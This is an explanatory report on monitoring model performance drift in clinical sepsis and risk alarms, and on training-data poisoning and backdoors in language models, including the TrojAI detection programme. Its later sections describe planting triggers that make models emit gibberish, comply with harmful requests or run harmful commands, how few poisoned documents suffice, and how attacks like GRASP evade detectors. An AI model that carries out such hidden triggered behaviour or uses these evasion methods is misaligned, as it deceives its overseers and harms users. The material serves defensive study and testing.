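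Something similar happened to a risk score at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former US soldiers. The score estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed it for more than five million veterans a year. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value (the share who had one of these outcomes) fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The share among all veterans fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

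The score always flags a tenth of veterans, so if it identifies a constant share of the outcomes, its positive predictive value falls in proportion to prevalence. The fall in prevalence from 3.8% to 3.0% would by itself lower that value from 18.3% to 14.4% (18.3% × 3.0/3.8), which is nearly the whole drop. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the model's inputs had shifted, mostly during the pandemic. But the model deteriorated just as much when they retrained it without the inputs they had linked to the drift, which fits the simpler explanation of lower prevalence.

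### Epic's revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. The new version switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ damage. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition didn't exist when the company developed the first model. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

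Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. On predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so Epic seems to have fixed much of the timing problem.

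The same study shows that results from one hospital are a poor guide to performance at another. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 25% at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

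The 60% sensitivity also does not cover all sepsis patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A doctor there would probably count them as missed, which would lower the sensitivity to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

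### Finding the limits before launch

A planner could have found most of these weaknesses before nurses received any alerts by splitting the test data into groups instead of averaging over all of it. For example, a model can be trained on some hospitals and tested on others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Holding back a cancer centre's data for testing might have revealed this problem in advance.

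Splitting data by period shows how quickly a model's performance declines. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than if it performed as well as it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. Such a test can reveal gradual change, but data from before 2020 would not have included COVID-19 patients.

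The alarm's performance can vary more between patient groups than between hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version of Epic's model in three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. In that age group, the alarm went off for about a third of the patients without sepsis. In patients under 34, it almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases. Results for men and women were similar.

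#### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live local data but staff don't see its scores. The hospital compares the scores with what happened to the patients, and the scores don't affect anyone's treatment. A silent trial also prevents alerts from influencing the data used to evaluate the model. Visible alerts may prompt clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics, and because Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify suspected infection, the alerts can make the model look more accurate than it is.

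Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran such a trial at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. They had retrained Epic's new version on about 250,000 local encounters from the year before. Its AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 new encounters, with no sign of decline from week to week. But two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to tell from septic ones. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

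The trial also measured how the number of cases and the AUC changed with the definition of sepsis. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and 3,881 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The AUC was 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition and 0.85 under the surveillance definition.

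Tuttle and colleagues also ran a silent trial, which exposed a problem with the usual way of evaluating these alarms. Most studies judge each hospital stay by the model's highest score. This suits the question of whether the alarm ever went off in time, but a nurse has to deal with every alert. When they instead judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for overload, lowered the AUC further to 0.53. An early false alert could silence a later correct one. They tested the version without local retraining, so a retrained model might do better.

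The size of a silent trial depends on the number of sepsis cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a planner needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 cases

At a prevalence of 3%, that takes about 12,300 encounters, or a month or two of encounters at a large hospital. For a group that makes up a tenth of patients, it takes ten times as many encounters in total.

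#### A limit for switching the alarm off

Before launch, the hospital should also write down what result would make it withdraw the alarm and who will decide. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, 9% to 10% of patients in the 24 hospitals had an alert on a given day. If the hospitals had set a limit of 14%, their combined figure would have crossed it in the third week after the first case, perhaps a week before Michigan paused its alarm. But the 14% limit is easy to pick with hindsight, and a hospital that sets its limit too low will switch off a useful alarm during an ordinary flu season.

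A fall in prevalence makes alerts less frequent, so a limit on the number of alerts would not catch it. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on positive predictive value, which it has to measure by checking a random sample of alerts against patients' records every month or so. It should also check some patients without alerts to find missed cases.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

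Record checks take time, and a hospital may want an estimate sooner. One method uses only the alert rate, together with the sensitivity and specificity from an earlier test. The alert rate a is the sum of correct and false alerts:

a = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = [a − (1 − c)] / [s − (1 − c)]

In the earlier example, the alert rate falls to 114 in 1,000, or 11.4%. The formula gives a prevalence of (0.114 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or 2%. Putting that into the formula for positive predictive value gives the correct 14%, so the hospital can detect the drop without diagnosing anyone.

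The estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients, chance alone can move the alert rate by about 2 percentage points either way, and the estimated prevalence by almost 3, which is more than the 2% the hospital is trying to measure. With 100,000 patients, the uncertainty in the estimated prevalence shrinks to about 0.3 points.

More data will not help if the sensitivity or specificity has changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 2%, but a new virus causes fevers that double the rate of false alarms, from 10% to 20% of patients without sepsis. The alert rate rises to 21.2%. The formula still uses the old false alarm rate, so the extra alerts raise its estimate of prevalence to 16% and its estimate of positive predictive value to 60%. The true positive predictive value has fallen from 14% to 7.5%. The hospital can detect this error only by checking patients' diagnoses.

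### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Retraining a model changes the product, so a manufacturer could need a new application each time. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer can instead describe its planned updates in advance and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, make them without a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer must specify and validate the changes, then carry them out exactly as planned.

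For a sepsis alarm, such a plan might allow yearly retraining on each hospital's records if the new version catches at least 60% of cases in every age group in the latest six months of data. A hospital could then quickly adjust the alarm for gradual changes in its patients. The plan would probably not cover a new disease.

The FDA's advice on monitoring is less settled. Its nonbinding January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends how and when manufacturers should describe in their applications their plans for monitoring performance after launch, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance*. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance. It has also asked the public how to measure and manage the performance of AI devices, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

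These documents are written for manufacturers and apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Hospitals remain responsible for the alert score, the silent trial and the decision to switch an alarm off. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that health systems commonly introduce sepsis alarms without a local test.

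## Poisoned training documents: what ordinary tests miss

Hospitals could find the sepsis alarm's unintended weaknesses by testing it on their own patients. A backdoor planted through poisoned training documents is harder to find by testing, because ordinary test questions rarely contain the phrase that triggers it.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports an experiment on how much poisoned training text an attacker needs. Researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the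 largest models learned from about 20 times as much text as the smallest. Some of the smaller models received half or double the standard amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger added and once without. They compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. Random words have a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

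An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase by the end of training was about 240 for the smallest models and at least 400 for the others. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

The controls were the same poisoned models, run without the trigger. Anthropic's charts show that their perplexity stayed low throughout training, which shows that the planted behaviour stays hidden when the trigger is absent. Finding out whether poisoning also makes a model worse in general requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model.

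Souly and colleagues made that comparison in a second experiment. They continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

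### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table shows what the two assumptions imply for the smallest and largest models. Its figures are based on a length of 1,680 tokens for every document, the average length of the poisoned ones.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
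|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to fill a 0.1% share | 7,100 | 155,000 |
| Documents to read for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 | 85,000 | 1.8 million |

If an attacker needs a fixed share, a large collection is its own protection, and a planner can ignore any source that supplies less than 0.1% of the text. If 250 documents are enough, any source that could supply 250 documents matters, and larger collections usually have more of those. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attacker has tampered with any given source. With S independent sources, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

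1 − 0.9999^S

This comes to 1% for 100 sources and 9.5% for 1,000.

The last row of the table shows why reading a sample of the data is a weak check. A tester who reads a random fraction x of the collection misses all 250 poisoned documents with a probability of about (1 − x)^250. To reduce that probability to 5%, the tester must read 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size. Reading 1.8 million documents at one a minute takes about 31,000 hours, and the tester must also recognise a poisoned document when reading it.

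Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data. That is a good reason not to treat 250 documents as a measure of the total effort an attack requires, but it means the planner's estimate depends heavily on how well the developer controls its sources.

### Why benchmark scores reveal so little

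Large amounts of poison do reduce a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

increase ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They measured no backdoors, and used larger shares than studies of backdoors do. But if the formula also holds for backdoor documents, 250 of them do less general damage in a larger collection, because they make up a smaller share. C rises with model size, which would offset part of this. The trigger works about as well in both cases, so general quality tests may become less useful for finding backdoors as training collections grow.

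A planner who chooses between models by benchmark score may even pick the poisoned one. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. One model, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of such requests and refused them all when the trigger was absent. It scored 75% on 100 easy science questions, while a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%. The original chatbot scored 95%, and part of the drop in both fine-tuned models came from trouble with the multiple-choice format.

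The same model also misbehaved about 7% of the time when a request contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, which could give a tester one small clue. In the Pythia experiments, further clean training quickly eliminated this response to similar phrases. Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger is a separate problem, which the US research programme TrojAI has studied.

### False medical claims without a trigger

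Poison can also work without a trigger, by teaching a model falsehoods that it repeats in answer to ordinary questions. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises their study, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, whose researchers led the study, corrupting 0.001% of the data was enough to make harmful answers significantly more likely.

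The main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, is that harmful content rose by 4.8% when the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation.

How hard such a rise is to detect depends on whether the 4.8% is in percentage points or relative to the clean model's rate. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of difficult medical questions. A rise of 4.8 percentage points would bring the poisoned model's rate to 24.8%, and a tester would need to check about 1,200 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A relative rise of 4.8% would bring the rate to only about 21%, and the tester would need about 28,000 answers from each.

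The most popular open-source medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, plausibly because a general benchmark covers a wide range of medicine. If 2% of its questions concern vaccines and the poison makes the model answer another 10% of those incorrectly, the total score drops by only 0.2 percentage points. A tester who suspects a particular topic can ask many questions about it, but an attacker has many topics to choose from.

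Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch the false answers. They compared each answer with a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. NYU Langone says the check works with any model and runs on ordinary consumer hardware.

As with the sepsis alarm, sensitivity alone doesn't show how useful the check would be. If 1% of answers were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, only 8 or 9 flags in 100 would be correct. The check depends on the knowledge graph being complete and up to date. Its great advantage is that the tester doesn't need to know how a falsehood got into the model, so it can also catch hallucinations.

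### Three points of entry

Poisoned text can enter a system through pretraining data (the huge body of text from which a model first learns language), fine-tuning data, or documents that the finished system consults while answering. At each point, a tester can ask for records of where the data came from, sample the data, or test what happens when a suspect source is removed. The effort these checks take and their value differ greatly across the three entry points.

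#### Pretraining data

Much pretraining data comes from the public web, where visitors can add text to pages that they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive a developer's filters. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the later filters. The product is the share of all crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the training data:

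0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open collection whose filters they used. But at that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. They posted nothing on real websites, whose protections against automated comments might stop many attempts. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser.

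A useful provenance record has to show more than the website's name. A respected newspaper's archive may include comments from anyone, so the tester should ask who could add text to a page and when the developer copied it. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new text from visitors, which calls for closer inspection.

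Such records also make sampling more practical. Suppose they show that outsiders could have written only 5% of the documents in the 260-billion-token collection. To have a 95% chance of seeing one of 250 poisoned documents, a tester would have to read about 92,000 documents instead of 1.8 million. This reduction holds only if the records are right and the attacker is an outsider.

Automatic filters can read everything, and they help even when they are imperfect. If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must supply

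250 / (1 − r)

To get 250 poisoned documents past a filter, an attacker needs 2,500 if the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 if it catches 99%. This calculation assumes a single catch rate, but a filter may catch nearly all poison of one kind and none of another. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for collections of images with text that looks for patterns across many examples. In tests of 19 configurations, the filter suppressed a variety of attacks, but it also removed good data from clean collections. The paper calls it "a useful defense, not a guarantee".

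Retraining without a suspect source is expensive at this stage because the developer has to repeat the pretraining, but a small model may be enough to identify the source. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in about nine hours on four multi-processor servers. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, a small model trained on the suspect source should pick up the same backdoor as a large one. The tester can then train a second small model without that source and see whether the behaviour disappears. The tester has to know the trigger, so this method helps trace a backdoor that somebody has already found.

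#### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, but an attacker may need fewer examples too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

A tester can often read a whole fine-tuning set, but may not recognise the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to make a model leak private data, with 5,040 ordinary ones. A random sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned example. But the poisoned examples resembled normal, relevant training material, and most of the automatic filters in the study detected none of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that poison can survive data screening.

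Another approach examines how each training example affects the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for models that summarise text, based on the idea that poisoned examples must influence a model unusually strongly to be effective. The method searches for unusually influential examples and then reverses their effect, so the developer doesn't have to fine-tune the model repeatedly. An attacker could try to spread the influence over many weaker examples, which would be harder to single out, but would then have to plant more of them.

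Provenance is easier to track here because contractors or volunteers often write the examples, and the developer can record who wrote each one. Retraining is also practical. If ten contractors supplied the data, the developer can train ten versions, each leaving out one contractor's examples. If the developer knows the trigger and suspects a single culprit, it can instead leave out half of the remaining suspects' examples in each round and find the culprit in at most four rounds.

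#### Documents consulted during use

A system that searches the web or a document store can take in poisoned content after training. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers influenced AI answers by altering public web content. An agent with a memory can retain poisoned content long after reading it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and relies on it in unrelated tasks weeks later.

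This kind of manipulation has also happened outside the laboratory. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups spread misinformation to mislead AI systems, and once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A Reddit forum devoted to poisoning AI systems started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. A log of the pages the search engine retrieved could show whether the false claim came from a search result or from the model's training.

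A tester should ask for a log of which documents the system retrieved for each answer, which versions it used, and who could edit them. The tester can then remove a suspect document and ask the question again, which serves the same purpose as retraining a model without the document but takes seconds. If an agent has a memory, the tester must also clear whatever it stored from the document. Because these checks are quick, a planner can include poisoned documents as a factor in routine tests.

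### Harm, later training and larger models

The 250-document experiment made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules. The chatbot that complied with harmful requests is more worrying, but planting that behaviour required access to the fine-tuning data, which is usually better protected than the public web.

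Training after the poisoning may also weaken a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further clean training gradually reduced the language switching. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples substantially reduced it in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar treatment almost eliminated it in Pythia. But the corrective examples paired German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose corrective examples that match it so well.

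A later experiment showed that harmful behaviour can survive ordinary clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned at most 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The agents could still run a harmful command when the trigger appeared, and almost never did so otherwise. The effect was stronger in larger models. At 4 billion parameters, before the later training, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

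All these models learned from the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the required number of documents stays constant as training sets grow. It does suggest that training a model to take harmful actions requires more poison than training it to produce gibberish. With about 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent ran the command for only 1.4% of the triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Those documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But this was a single run, and the agent had gone through much more training after the poisoning.

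Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a poison that had no trigger and taught models to prefer one company over a rival. Before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, their largest model chose the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. The contrast with triggered poisons may arise because ordinary instruction examples change how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely affect its response to a trigger.

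A planner should therefore test the finished model and not count on later training to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling the sources of pretraining data but consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A developer can restrict what the agent may do and require human approval for risky commands. Like the knowledge-graph check, these measures don't depend on finding the trigger.

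Whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models is an open question. Sackley's *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* describes the result as applying to a model with "over 13 billion parameters", but 13 billion was the largest size in the experiment. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results in which the required number of examples rises extremely slowly with the size of the dataset. They warn that other formulas fit the same range of data about as well, so extrapolating to much larger training sets is risky. It is safer for planners to assume a constant number, because if they are wrong, the main result is some unnecessary checking of small sources, whereas wrongly assuming a fixed share of the training data could leave the poisoned source unchecked.

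## The TrojAI programme: testing a model for a hidden trigger

People who download a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, so they must work out from the model alone whether somebody has planted a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the thousands of clean and poisoned models that the programme trained, and the detectors that research teams built to tell them apart. The best detectors did well on most kinds of model, but many got worse when the models changed.

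### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor consists of a trigger, a set of inputs on which the trigger works, and the output that the attacker wants. Let g be a clean model and f a poisoned one. Let A(x) be the input x with the trigger added, B the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and t the attacker's chosen output. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

f(x) = g(x) for every x without the trigger

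f(A(x)) = t for every x in B

Real backdoors meet both conditions only approximately. The share of triggered inputs that produce t is the attack success rate.

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, gives the example of a model that sorts people in pictures into soldiers and civilians. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. The trigger is the patch, B is the set of pictures of soldiers, and t is "civilian".

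### Why random prompts miss the trigger

Suppose the trigger for a language model is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such sequences. A million random three-word prompts cover at most one in 125 million of them. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying every sequence would take almost 4,000 years.

Longer prompts help a little. A prompt of 1,000 random words contains 998 three-word sequences, so a million such prompts cover about 8 of every million possible sequences. A tester looking for a one-word trigger can try all 50,000 words in less than a minute, but each further word in the trigger multiplies the work by 50,000.

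An attacker probably won't choose a trigger's words at random, which helps the tester somewhat. Reese and colleagues found that odd combinations of words make precise triggers but are easy for people to notice. A common phrase is less noticeable, but users may type it by accident. A tester might therefore try familiar phrases first.

A trigger can be a topic rather than a fixed word. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model drop its safety rules when a question touches on a topic such as computer science. Many test questions would touch on that topic, but the fault would show only in those that were also harmful.

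### The rounds and the scoring

IARPA wanted software that could detect trojans, its word for backdoors, in models before deployment. Each team in the programme had to examine a trained model and state the probability that it contained a trojan.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several partners. For each round, they trained a new collection of models and poisoned about half. They published some of the models, along with which ones were poisoned, so teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which ran without internet access or human help. Because a team could submit roughly every 12 hours and might gradually tune its detector to the hidden models, NIST held back a further set to check for this.

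Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models in 27 collections. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and agents that navigate simulated worlds. Only 194 of them, or 1%, were large language models, in three collections, and the largest model of this kind had 9 billion parameters.

The test team deliberately made some triggers hard to find. Some worked only on one class of object, in one part of a picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. A model could contain up to four triggers.

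NIST first scored the detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability of p to the correct answer, its penalty for that model is

−ln p

A detector that answers 50% every time scores 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes score much worse. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned scores 2.3, and giving it 99.9% scores 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent much of their time adjusting the numbers. The programme later switched to the AUC, the measure used for the sepsis alarm. Here it is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher probability of being poisoned than it gives a random clean one.

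### Reconstructing the trigger

One family of detectors tries to work backwards from a model's behaviour to its trigger. Applied to a classifier of road signs, the method goes roughly as follows:

1. The detector takes clean pictures of stop signs and picks a suspected target, such as "speed limit".
2. It adds the same faint patch to every picture and calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would alter the model's score for "speed limit".
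3. It changes the patch in the direction that raises the score, with a penalty for large patches, and repeats this many times.
4. It does the same for other pairs of signs.
5. It compares the patches. If one pair needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody has probably planted a trigger there.

This search is far more efficient than random testing because each calculation gives the direction of the next step, but it requires access to the model's internals. Text is harder to search than pictures because there is no halfway point between two words. Researchers at Purdue University and their partners solved this by starting with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually forcing it towards a single word.

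A search can still be slow when there are many possible targets. In one round on object detectors, teams had ten minutes per model, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue group's scanner, ODSCAN, dropped unpromising candidates early and finished in a few hundred seconds.

The method assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same, which isn't true of a filter that tints the whole picture. It also assumes that small improvements lead towards the trigger. Members of the programme designed an attack called GRASP that makes the model respond less sharply to changes around the trigger, and it evaded detectors of this kind.

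False alarms are another problem, because clean models have weak points too. In some clean object detectors, a suitable patch works more than half the time. Reconstructed versions of real triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone can't distinguish a clean model from one with a hidden trigger.

A method called Ex-Ray is used to examine what the patch changes inside the model. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses. If the patch affects a face-recognition model in the same way as swapping their noses would, it exploits a natural difference between them and could work without anyone having planted a trigger. Adding this check improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

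A natural weakness may still deserve attention. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that classifies buildings in aerial pictures and has learned to treat playing fields as a sign of a school. An enemy could hide a military base from it by building a football pitch there. Flagging this model is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether somebody tampered with it, but correct if the tester wants to know whether it is safe to use.

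### Classifying models by their weights

The other family of detectors learns from examples what poisoned models look like inside:

1. The developers collect many models that they know to be clean or poisoned.
2. They reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the largest, smallest and average weight (another word for parameter) in each layer.
3. They train a classifier to separate the two groups.
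4. They calculate the same numbers for a new model and let the classifier judge it.

This is usually quick and requires no test inputs. In one malware round, a detector of this kind checked all the models in about ten minutes.

Poisoning can leave a simple mark on a model's weights. The last layer of a typical classifier has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger is to make the model give the same answer for every input, the row for that answer must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. Its weights then add up to an unusually high total, which a standard outlier test can detect.

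Other detectors examine how a model reacts to its inputs. One calculated how small changes in a navigation agent's input would affect its next move. In an example with lava in the agent's path, a clean agent's reactions steered it away, while a poisoned agent lacked those reactions. This detector reached an AUC of 0.99 in one simulated world and, without adjustment, 0.98 in another.

A classifier trained on weights relies on the attacker's model resembling its training examples, including in how the models were made. If two models start from different random weights, a weight in the same position can have a different role in each. Sorting the weights by size partly solves this problem. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit networks trained from scratch, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 for a group of image networks that started from pretrained models, because sorting discards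 useful information about position.

An attacker who knows the method can also shape the weights to look normal. Larger models make this easier, because the attacker can spread the change over more weights.

### Results by type of model

The table shows the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in seven rounds. The last column includes some methods that analyse a model's behaviour without reconstructing a trigger.

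| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger or behaviour analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
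| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two rounds on object detectors show how much results depend on the variety of models. The 2022 round used two model designs and one set of pictures, and weight analysis worked as well as trigger reconstruction. The 2023 round used more varied designs and pictures, and one weight-analysis method fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than chance, even though its developers had new examples to train it on.

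The test team also ran detectors built for one round on models from other rounds, without retraining the detectors. They used three rounds of image classifiers, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. One leading team's August detectors did well on the August models, less well on December's and badly on February's. The same team's February detectors did well on the August and February models and reasonably well on December's. Another team's February detectors did well only on the February models.

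A detector may work better on a new trigger than on a new kind of model. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, researchers trained a classifier on the weights of models with one trigger, such as a checkerboard, and tested it on models with another, such as a watermark. The AUC was as high as 0.99, but the model designs and training pictures stayed the same.

NIST warns on its results page that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't measure a detector's general quality. A planner should therefore try one of these detectors on clean and poisoned versions of the model in question before using it.

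### Detectors for large language models

The perfect score for language models came partly from a method called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output to avoid searching through the huge number of possible triggers. This works because a poisoned model that has been trained many times on a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger.

BAIT adds the same first word of an answer to each of a set of ordinary prompts. It then finds the next word to which the model assigns the highest average probability across the prompts, adds that word to each and repeats. Normally the continuation depends on the prompt, so no word stays very likely across all of them. If a whole sentence stays very likely whatever the prompt, BAIT flags the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it has to try only 50,000 first words, instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triggers.

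In a wider test on 125 language models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. BAIT's developers had made 110 of the models themselves, using fixed sentences as the attacker's output, the kind of backdoor the method assumes.

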